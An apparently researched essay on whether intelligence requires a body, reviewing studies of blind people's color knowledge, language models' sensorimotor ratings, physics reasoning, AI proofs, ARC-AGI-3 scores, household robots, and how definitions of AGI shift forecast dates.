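People who have been blind since early in life know a lot about color. In 1978 the psychologist Gloria Marmor asked students who had been blind from early in life to judge how similar pairs of colors are, and their answers produced something close to the color wheel. More recently, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2021) separated knowledge of facts about color from an understanding of how color works. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red, but they reasoned about color in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs,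 were more likely to be the same color than two cars, and they gave similar explanations, such as that a stop sign's color helps it do its job while a car's does not. The blind adults also reasoned this way about imaginary objects that nobody could have told them about.

A study by Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) suggests that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. When blind and sighted adults sorted animals by appearance, the two groups agreed well about shape and much less about color, even though color is the easiest feature to describe in a word. If blind people relied mainly on memorized descriptions, the two groups should have agreed most about color.

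Blind people lack the experience of seeing color, the ability to tell an object's color without help, and some of the facts that sighted people pick up without trying. Even so, their knowledge of color is good evidence that language can convey a working understanding of something a learner has never perceived, which is more than LeCun allowed in his 2022 argument.

Blind people's knowledge of color is weaker evidence about machines than about people. Blind people learn color words after years of handling objects, and *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) points out that touch and internal sensations can make up for some missing visual knowledge. A text-only model has no other senses to draw on. Compared with blind people, it also tends to know many more facts such as the color of bananas, but its reasoning about new cases is less certain.

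### Rating 4,442 words

Xu and colleagues compared people and models on a much wider range of concepts. They used two existing sets of human ratings for the same 4,442 words. Some questions were about emotion or imagination, such as how pleasant a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others asked how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave the instructions those people had followed to GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, and GPT-4, which was also trained on images, and ran each model four times.

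The table gives the correlation between the models' average ratings and people's in the 2023 version of the study. A value of 1 means the model and people ranked the words in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

| What the ratings are about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| Ease of picturing | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
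| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Median of the 7 emotional and other non-sensorimotor scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the 11 sensory and motor scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The final version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* as *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added models from Google. Agreement was again highest for the non-sensorimotor scales, lower for the senses and lowest for movement, as defenders of embodiment would predict.

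GPT-4's advantage also seems to come from learning from images. The more closely a scale was tied to sight in people's own ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on it, with a correlation of 0.77. The pattern faded when the researchers compared the gains with less visual scales instead. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. The jump from 0.26 to 0.91 for ease of picturing is so large that GPT-3.5 may have partly misunderstood the question.

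People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared single runs of each model with individual people. On touch, taste, sight, internal sensations and actions with the hands and arms, GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as closely as they agreed with each other. It agreed less closely on hearing, smell and actions with other parts of the body. GPT-4 had no sense of touch or taste, so direct experience can't be the only way to learn what people report about these senses.

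People's ratings of a single word can also blur several meanings together. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* collects ratings for ambiguous words in context. It also describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's sensorimotor ratings. The model may already have had the information and needed to learn how people use the scale, or it may have learned the missing information from the ratings. Either way, it improved through training on more human ratings, without getting a body or a camera.

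The ratings in this test measure what a model knows about human experience, and it would not be surprising if a model without a body knew less about that. A low score does not show that the model is ignorant of physics. Someone who wrongly guesses how strongly people associate "ladder" with their feet may still know that a ladder on ice will slip.

Newer models still treat concepts differently from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people had listed the properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 language models, including leading ones. People tend to mention sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' mix of properties never correlated with the human mix above 0.37, while groups of people matched each other above 0.9. Yet models could recover the sensory associations when asked about them directly, and the researchers found internal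 features related to those associations in Google's Gemma models. So the models had much of the information but did not use it unless asked directly, possibly because developers train them to answer as a reference book would.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model may know many facts about falling objects without having anything like a theory of them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and gets 83 percent of a set of test questions right. The other calculates

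*d* = ½*gt*²

where *d* is the distance and *t* the time. It gets only 76 percent right, because it ignores air resistance. Someone who judges by test scores will say that the table understands falling better. Someone who judges by what is inside will prefer the formula, which represents how distance depends on time. The formula can also do something that the table can't. It gives 19.6 meters for a two-second fall on Earth, and anyone who replaces *g* with the Moon's 1.6 gets 3.2 meters for the same fall there.

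In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested which of these a trained network resembles. They trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, in the early 1600s. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

which depends on the two masses, the distance *r* between them and a constant *G*. The same law covers tides, falling apples and spacecraft.

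If the network had found something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict the forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it such examples, and it still predicted them badly. The formulas they fitted to its predictions were complicated, made no physical sense, and differed from one set of solar systems to another. The network seems to have learned rules that worked for the orbits it was predicting but did not carry over to a new task.

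Vafa and colleagues also applied the method to Othello, where models tended to treat two different boards as alike if the same moves were legal on both. Li and colleagues showed that the network contains the position of the discs and that this information affects its choices. Both results can be true because a network can contain that information and still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues found that models did better on new tasks when they relied more on the true state of the world.

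The orbit model wasn't trained on text, so its failure doesn't support images over text. If anything, the experiment weakens LeCun's case, because the network was trained on detailed observations of a simple physical world and learned to predict it without learning the law of gravity. LeCun could answer that it predicted exact positions instead of an abstract summary, but nobody has shown that a JEPA would have found the law. A language model, by contrast, can state Newton's law because Newton wrote it down. Text contains less detail than observation, but it includes discoveries that took people centuries to make.

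### Everyday physics

A model can state a physical law and still fail to see that it applies. In an example from *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023), a parent and a toddler pushed toy vehicles off a table, and the parent's big truck landed much further away than the toddler's little sedan. Asked why, GPT-4 wrongly said that the truck was heavier and so had more momentum, which carried it further.

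That explanation is wrong. Both toys take the same time to reach the floor, about 0.4 seconds from a table 75 centimeters high, so the distance depends on how fast they leave the edge. At 1 meter per second a toy lands about 40 centimeters away, and at 2 meters per second about 80. The same push would make a heavier truck leave more slowly and land closer. The obvious explanation is that an adult pushes harder than a toddler. GPT-4 had the definition of momentum right but applied it to the wrong question. It answered many other conceptual questions well.

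Adding images did not immediately solve the problem. In February 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues tested several systems on pairs of videos, one showing a possible event and the other an impossible one, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The original V-JEPA, trained only on video, identified the impossible event 98 percent of the time on one set of simple scenes. Language models that accept images and video did little better than chance. This is the clearest experimental support for LeCun's view that attaching vision to a language model is not the same as learning from video. That support weakened in June 2025, when Meta released a harder test, IntPhys 2, on which most models of every kind performed at chance level while people were almost always right.

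These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The unevenness they showed has been slower to disappear. Tenenbaum reports in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026) that in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics contest, but less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders. Although the latter contest doesn't test physics, the result shows that a high score on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on problems that people find easy.

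Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, blames the order in which these models learn. In people and other animals, he argues, the ability to model the world comes before language and makes language easier to learn. Mice have no language and brains about a thousandth the size of a human's, yet they find their way around and handle objects. He also thinks brains are built from the start to model the world, rather than learning to do so by predicting what they see. So he thinks machines lack the right initial structure, rather than a body or video, and he disagrees with both LeCun and the companies that build language models.

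His group's solution is to have a language model translate a description into a program that represents the possible situations and their probabilities, and a separate method calculate what follows, so the language model only has to understand the words. Current language models can do something similar when they write and run a simulation themselves. For a problem like the toy truck, the difficult part is recognizing which quantities matter. A model that recognized them could calculate the landing point exactly, using equations it could learn from text.

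### From knowing to doing

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, much as Harnad does, that models borrow their grounding from the people who wrote the text. On this view, models succeed where people have written plenty of accurate and consistent descriptions, and fail elsewhere. That would explain why LeCun's table was a poor example and his long tail of unusual questions is a better one. The view doesn't explain the Othello model, which handled openings missing from its training data, or GPT-3's success with directions it had been given no examples of.

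Models can also fail to use what they know in tasks that involve only language. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to write one. In another test, GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly 51 percent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13 percent when it was unlikely, although the decoding steps were identical. Neither failure involves the senses, so some mistakes about the physical world may also come from unreliable reasoning rather than missing experience, and a body would not correct those.

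The experiments support different conclusions about facts, usable models and action:

| Experiment | What the system learned from | Does it know the facts? | Does it have a model it can use? | Can it act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed table (GPT-4) | Text and images | Yes | For familiar cases at least | Not tested |
| Othello | Lists of moves | Yes, the position of the discs | Yes, for finding legal moves | Only by naming moves |
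| Places and dates (Llama 2) | Text | Yes, approximately | Not tested | Not tested |
| Colors and directions | Text | Yes, how they relate | Yes, with a few examples of directions | Not tested |
| Word ratings (GPT-3.5) | Text | Partly, and least for the senses and movement | Not tested | Not tested |
| Word ratings (GPT-4) | Text and images | More than GPT-3.5, especially about sight | Not tested | Not tested |
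| Orbits | Simulated orbits | Yes, where planets go next | Not one that extends to forces | Not tested |
| Impossible events (V-JEPA) | Video | Yes, in simple scenes | For spotting impossible events | Not in this test |

The last column is nearly empty because these experiments asked for words, ratings or predictions. LeCun expects models trained on text to fail most clearly at action. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that a language model could plan a trip from New York to Paris in as much detail as words allow, such as taking a taxi to the airport, but could not specify, millisecond by millisecond, the muscle movements needed to stand up from a chair. Like surfing, standing up is a sensorimotor skill that people can't fully put into words, but a model without that skill could still plan the trip.

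## What AI does on screens and what robots do in the world

Moravec expected physical tasks such as standing up from a chair to be much harder to automate than reasoning. As of December 2026, programs have overtaken people at some of the hardest reasoning tasks. Robots have improved too, but researchers test them less often, and the results are much more modest.

### Proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code for proof checkers.

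Bigger results followed in November, when AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Later that month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a claim about how much work certain calculations take. For a grid of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. They look almost the same, but there are shortcuts for computing the determinant of a large grid. A computer can find a 20-by-20 determinant in a few thousand steps, while writing out the permanent takes about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The new proofs show that no shortcut can reduce the work for the permanent to a fixed power of the grid's size.

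On December 4 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. This result poses a problem for one version of the embodiment thesis. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematics out of bodily experience, understanding sets as containers and numbers as steps along a path. The model has no such experience, though Lakoff and Núñez could reply that it learned from mathematicians who did. On that account, bodies matter to the history of mathematics, but a system without one can still inherit the results and extend them.

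### Long tasks at a computer

METR measures a broader range of work, most of it in software. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people using a "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people ten hours in minutes, or may fail at it.

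The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

The models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did not match people.

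AI agents also do less well at everyday research than the 27-hour figure would lead one to expect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to grade the answers.

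That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it gives little support to the view that intelligence needs a body. Vague goals and untidy code are difficult for reasons unrelated to having a body. Damasio might say that the agents lack judgment because nothing is at stake for them, but OpenAI's estimate for the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23 percent in March while the agents still had no bodies.

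### Games without instructions

Models are trained on an enormous amount of text about mathematics and programming. François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation designed a test of how they perform without that advantage. *ARC-AGI-3*, a 2026 paper by the foundation, describes 135 small video games, each new to the player, with no instructions and no stated goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and nothing changes until the player acts. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar pictures. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

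In a game called ls20, the player uses four arrow keys and has to discover what they move. Players aren't told the aim, which the blogger jyesawtellrickson describes in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo* as reaching a target with a matching shape, color and rotation before energy runs out. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes how the preview version gets harder from level to level. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key and use it until the key opens the exit. The second level adds pellets that restore energy, the third makes color matter, and by the eighth the player can see only part of the map.

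The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, ten on each game, and kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So when the foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that some people solved each one, and a typical person might not finish them all. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model's score for the level is

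(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1 percent. The score can slightly exceed 100 percent on a single level but not on a whole game, and later levels count for more.

The formula penalizes trial and error because trial and error can solve many levels. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program that learned nothing and only mapped which actions it had tried in each position. It solved 30 of the preview's 52 levels, given up to 96,000 actions per game. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 5 levels in three of the games, and a program that pressed keys at random solved 6.

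Language models overtook people on this test within months. The table combines the scores in the foundation's paper with later ones from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 (OpenAI) | 99.95% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.72% |
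| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 100.00% |

Part of the rise comes from a change in the test conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its own written notes, which is close to how the foundation tested models in March. It scored up to 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Even 62.7 percent is far above the March scores. With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, but the best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt.

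Astra's notes show that it worked out the rules of each game and wrote them in its own shorthand, recording, for example, where the player stood, which way it faced and what it carried. In a separate trial, where it had tools for running code, it wrote a program to predict where the moving guards in a maze would go, and compared the predictions with what happened. LeCun has long argued that AI needs world models. Astra, which is built on a language model, constructed one out of symbols for a world it had never seen.

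The games in ARC-AGI-3 are still much simpler than a kitchen. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the games wait for the player to act because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. ARC-AGI-3 therefore belongs with the reasoning tasks in Moravec's paradox, where computers were already strong, rather than with perception and movement.

### Are mathematics and code special cases?

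At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most real-world events are far less predictable. The Korea Times also quotes him as saying that understanding language "turns out to be easy".

He said this about a week after OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts but before the proofs of November and December, so he did not invent the exception to explain those proofs away, and they fit what he had said. The exception does look like an afterthought beside his earlier writing. In 2022 he and Browning cited a model's inability to do long division as a sign of shallow understanding. By the summer of 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he could no longer cite failure at mathematics as evidence.

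"Predictable" is also the wrong word for a proof that had eluded mathematicians since 1859. A better explanation, as with AlphaProof, is that a computer can check the results. *ARC-AGI-3* makes this point about reasoning models in general, and adds that they must start with enough knowledge of the subject. If so, models should struggle wherever feedback is slow or vague. That would include the research tasks that METR's staff marked by hand as well as work in kitchens, so the dividing line would not be between digital and physical tasks.

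LeCun's main evidence from the physical world is three comparisons he has repeated for years: a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table the first time someone asks, and no robot understands the physical world as well as a house cat.

### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Twenty hours is low, since most American states require about 50 hours of supervised practice. That much practice also doesn't make anyone a good driver, as drivers aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers.

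Driverless cars already do better than that in the places where they operate. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, the company's researchers found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. These cars work only in areas that Waymo has prepared for, and they can ask remote staff for advice. In Seoul, LeCun pointed out that nobody has built a "level five" car, one that can drive anywhere a person can. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why that is harder. Traffic lights went out across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked streets while they waited for staff to confirm what to do.

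LeCun's comparison is mainly about how quickly people learn, and he has a strong case on that point. At 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice covers 600 miles. By 2021 Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, over 30,000 times as far, and another 20 billion in simulation. But a teenager has also spent 16 years watching things move and learning what people tend to do. LeCun makes this point himself, because he thinks machines should also learn how the world works before they learn to drive. The comparison supports that approach, but it would support embodiment only if those 16 years had to be spent in a body. The billions of simulated miles suggest that at least some of the experience can be virtual.

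### From a sentence to a movement

Household robots have advanced mostly through vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, shows the basic method. Its developers started with a model trained on internet text and images. They divided the range of each movement, such as moving the gripper left or right, into 256 steps and gave each step a token. If the gripper can move up to 10 centimeters either way, one step is about 0.8 millimeters. They then trained the model on recordings of a robot so that, given a picture of a table and the words "pick up the apple", it predicted movement tokens the same way it predicted words.

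In more than 6,000 trials, RT-2 succeeded 62 percent of the time with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that its robot training had not covered. An earlier model, which lacked RT-2's internet training, succeeded 32 percent of the time. When asked to pick up the extinct animal, RT-2 chose a toy dinosaur, although it had not learned from robot recordings which animals are extinct.

Predicting movements one token at a time is slow, so Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, used a different method in its 2024 model π0. The model produces up to a second of movement at once by starting from random numbers and gradually correcting them. In training, the software mixes a correct movement *a* with random noise *ε*:

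*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

where *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the correct movement). The network sees the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the correct movement, *a* − *ε*. To act, it starts from new noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. If the correct movement is 8 centimeters and the noise happens to be −2, the direction is 10, and ten steps of 1 centimeter each arrive at 8.

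This avoids the averaging problem that LeCun described with the falling pen. If people in the recordings sometimes passed a vase on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot that learned the average path would hit it. Here, the random numbers determine which side the robot takes.

### Clearing the table

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a later model, π0.5, in homes that were not in its training data. The model put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and tidied bedrooms, though it often made mistakes. It first writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", then produces the movement. Only 2.4 percent of the examples in its main stage of training showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, images and text. After training on recordings from about 100 homes, π0.5 did nearly as well in a new home as a model that had also trained in that home.

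Google's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, took on more delicate work. After extra training on each of six long tasks, such as folding origami, it succeeded 79 percent of the time on average. It succeeded every time in packing a lunch box, which takes more than two minutes. It also succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on seven of eight shorter tasks, after at most 100 demonstrations of each. LeCun's comparison is about this need for demonstrations, since a ten-year-old can learn to pack a lunch with far fewer than a hundred.

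In late 2025, Physical Intelligence's model π\*0.6 learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections, which more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. In one run it made espresso for 13 hours. In April 2026 the company reported that π0.7 could fold shirts with a robot even though its training data included no recordings of that robot folding. It also reported that the model did this about as successfully as expert human operators using that robot for the first time.

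In October 2026, LeCun was still saying that no robot could do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and the published results are consistent with that. Robots can now do many parts of clearing a table in an unfamiliar home, but a child can also handle a full glass, a wobbling stack of plates and a cat on the table, and rarely breaks anything.

### The house cat

In April 2026 a humanoid robot from the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human record of about 57. Four-legged robots have also become agile. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich described how one called ANYmal climbed onto boxes and jumped gaps at up to two meters a second.

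Robots like ANYmal do most of their learning to walk in simulation. In 2021 a group from ETH Zurich and NVIDIA trained thousands of simulated copies at once and had them walking on flat ground in under four minutes. Developers vary the friction, weight and terrain from one copy to the next, so that the conditions a real robot meets resemble those it was trained on. Even for walking, a robot can do nearly all of its practice in a simulated body.

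LeCun's point about cats is more about what they understand than how they run. A cat remembers where things are, judges whether a shelf will hold it, and plans a route to the top of a cupboard. No standard test gives cats and robots the same tasks, so his claim is hard to check. It is probably true of planning and moving in an unfamiliar house. But a cat would score zero on ARC-AGI-3 and cannot pack a lunch box, so "smarter than a cat" is not a single level that machines have either reached or missed.

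### A language model in charge of a robot

A robot may fail because it moves clumsily or because it misjudges the situation. *Butter-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in October 2025, separates these causes by making the movements easy. The robot was a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner, and a language model steered it with simple commands, such as to drive to a point or take a photograph. Its task was to deliver butter in an office, which included working out which of several packages contained the butter, noticing that the person who had asked for it was no longer there, and waiting for them to confirm they had taken it.

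Each model had five attempts at each part of the job. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent on average, while people who controlled the robot through the same interface completed 95 percent. The models were worst at planning routes in several stages and at waiting for confirmation. A Google model trained specially for robots did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since people did well with the same robot, the gap can't be due to its hardware. But these were 2025 models, and language models that year also failed almost completely at the preview of ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weak evidence of what Astra would do.

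BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford University, tests the movements as well. It simulates a thousand household activities that people said they wanted robots to do. In a 2025 competition, teams received 10,000 demonstrations of 50 of these activities, many of which take several minutes. The winning entry, an adapted version of π0.5, scored 26 percent, with partial credit for unfinished jobs.

LeCun's argument about multiplying errors applies fairly well to long robot jobs, because some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. But a robot can recover from others, such as dropping a spoon, and learning to do so is part of what made π\*0.6 more reliable.

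### Why robots lag behind

The roboticist Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, blames a shortage of data. In a 2025 article he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text that large language models learn from. The figure is easy to reproduce. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and at 240 words a minute, reading them without a break takes

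11 × 10^12 / (240 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 87,000 years

or roughly 760 million hours. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, so the gap was a factor of about 76,000. In November 2025 another company, Generalist AI, announced that it had collected 270,000 hours, which reduces the factor to about 2,800. An hour of reading and an hour of robot video are not equivalent, so these ratios do not show how much data a robot needs. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, after which they can collect data as they work, as Waymo's cars do.

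Rodney Brooks, who built Genghis, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that video cannot teach dexterity because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. In an experiment he described, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. He also pointed out that engineers had decades of experience recording sound and images before networks learned from them, and have nothing comparable for touch. In *FeelWorld*, touch doubled a robot's success at inserting a USB plug, which supports his argument.

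Researchers can test both Brooks's explanation and the idea that the hardware is to blame by having a person control the robot remotely. In 2008 Stanford researchers used remote control to have a robot called PR1 tidy a living room. More recently, operators have used inexpensive robot arms to cook shrimp and fold clothes, watching through cameras and feeling nothing at the robot's fingertips. Since people can do this much with poor hands and no touch, the robots' own control systems must account for much of the gap. Hardware and touch account for some of it. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried 1X's household robot NEO in 2025, it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it.

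LeCun blames the design of the control systems. Others have reached a similar view. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who left a doctorate on language models to found Overworld, which builds AI to navigate worlds. In June 2026 he said fundamental research on language models was basically over and only applications remained. Within three months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from under 1 percent to nearly 100.

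The robot evidence on this point is mixed. V-JEPA 2 handled cups better than one vision-language-action model while using far less robot data, but models descended from language models have produced the most impressive results in unfamiliar homes. A shortage of data explains the gap about as well as a faulty design does, and will continue to until someone trains both designs on the same data and tests them in the same kitchens.

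### What language-based robots mean for the three positions

As Bakshi noted, these robot models acquire their concepts before they get a body, and the knowledge from the internet carries over. RT-2 recognized the dinosaur, and a version of π0.5 that Physical Intelligence trained without internet data was worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects. Learning concepts first should work badly if intelligence has to develop through a body.

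Someone who thinks a body is part of intelligence can reply that these robots are still clumsy, and that real understanding will come with enough experience in a body. If so, that experience should also improve a model's thinking about matters unrelated to movement. An early test, Google's PaLM-E from 2023, suggests otherwise. Its developers trained language models on images and robot tasks, then measured how well the models still generated language. The smallest model lost 87 percent of its earlier performance, while the largest lost only 4 percent but still did not improve. PaLM-E learned from few robot recordings by current standards, so a larger experiment might turn out differently.

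LeCun can accept robots that learn from internet images, since he has always granted that a machine could learn about the world by watching. The success of training robots to walk in simulation also supports his view. He did not expect a model trained first to predict text to be such a useful starting point for a robot. He can still point out that π0.5 needed recordings from about 100 homes before it could tidy a new one, while a child needs only one home.

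People who think that intelligence needs neither a body nor a rich world can cite the proofs as evidence, and they never claimed that a system good at proofs would also be good at washing dishes. ARC-AGI-3 supports their view less than it seems to, because Astra learned those games by acting and observing what changed. LeCun and Ma and Narayanan ask for this kind of contact with a world, although the world in these games was only 64 cells wide.

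## How the disagreement changes forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

AI is now much better at computer work than at physical work such as cooking, so the date people give for AGI depends heavily on whether their definition includes physical work. Two people can agree on which machines engineers will build and when, and still give dates decades apart.

### The same future under three definitions

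Suppose that from the start of 2028, AI can do anything a person does at a computer. The share of physical work that robots can do then rises at a steady rate until, *D* years later, they can do all of it.

Someone who uses Legg's or Hendrycks's definition, which both leave out physical tasks, could say that AGI arrived in 2028, whatever *D* is. Someone who thinks AGI must be able to do all human work will say 2028 + *D*. OpenAI's charter asks for "most economically valuable work", so its date depends on how much of that value comes from desk work. If the share is *w*, and *w* is less than half, machines pass the halfway mark after

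*D* × (0.5 − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

more years. If desk work makes up 40 percent of the total, for example, robots have to add 10 points out of the remaining 60, which takes a sixth of *D*.

| Delay for physical work | Cognitive tasks only | Most valuable work, if 40% is desk work | All human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2028 | mid-2028 | 2031 |
| 12 years | 2028 | 2030 | 2040 |
| 30 years | 2028 | 2033 | 2058 |

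Two people may both expect AI to reach general cognitive ability in 2028 and capable robots to follow in 2058, yet give dates for AGI that are 30 years apart because only one of them counts physical tasks. A shared definition can also hide a disagreement. Two people who count only cognitive tasks will both say 2028, even if one expects capable robots by 2031 and the other not until 2058.

Toner describes a conversation in which one person uses "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 model with some tools, another an AI that could run civilization without people, and a third a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. She recommends naming a specific milestone instead, such as AI that fully automates AI research. Naming milestones would also help with the table, since people can dispute a specific claim like "robots can do all physical work by 2058."

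### What the published forecasts require

Legg's forecast covers only cognitive tasks. According to The Decoder, he gives a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after that.

Legg therefore expects machines to master ordinary thinking first and exceptional thinking later. The proofs of late 2026 suggest that this order may be partly reversed, because a model that settles famous conjectures may still fail at something most office workers can do. If machines master ordinary tasks last, Legg's two dates could fall close together.

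Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts for accuracy, has one question about a "weakly general" AI and another about a general one. For the weak question, a single system has to hold a convincing typed conversation, solve puzzles like LeCun's about the trophy and the suitcase, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Models can probably do most of this already, but one system has to do all of it, and the forecast also depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests and announce the result.

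The stricter question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), adds a robotics requirement. Longterm Wiki lists its requirements as passing a Turing test, scoring highly on exam questions and programming problems, and having robotic abilities. To meet the robotics requirement, the system must assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

In 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the weak question and November 2030 for the stricter one, a gap of a little over three years. The gap is much wider among forecasts that are less optimistic:

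| | Weak question | Stricter question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest quarter of the forecast ends | September 2026 | March 2028 | 1.5 years |
| Median | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 years |
| Latest quarter begins | November 2029 | October 2036 | 6.9 years |

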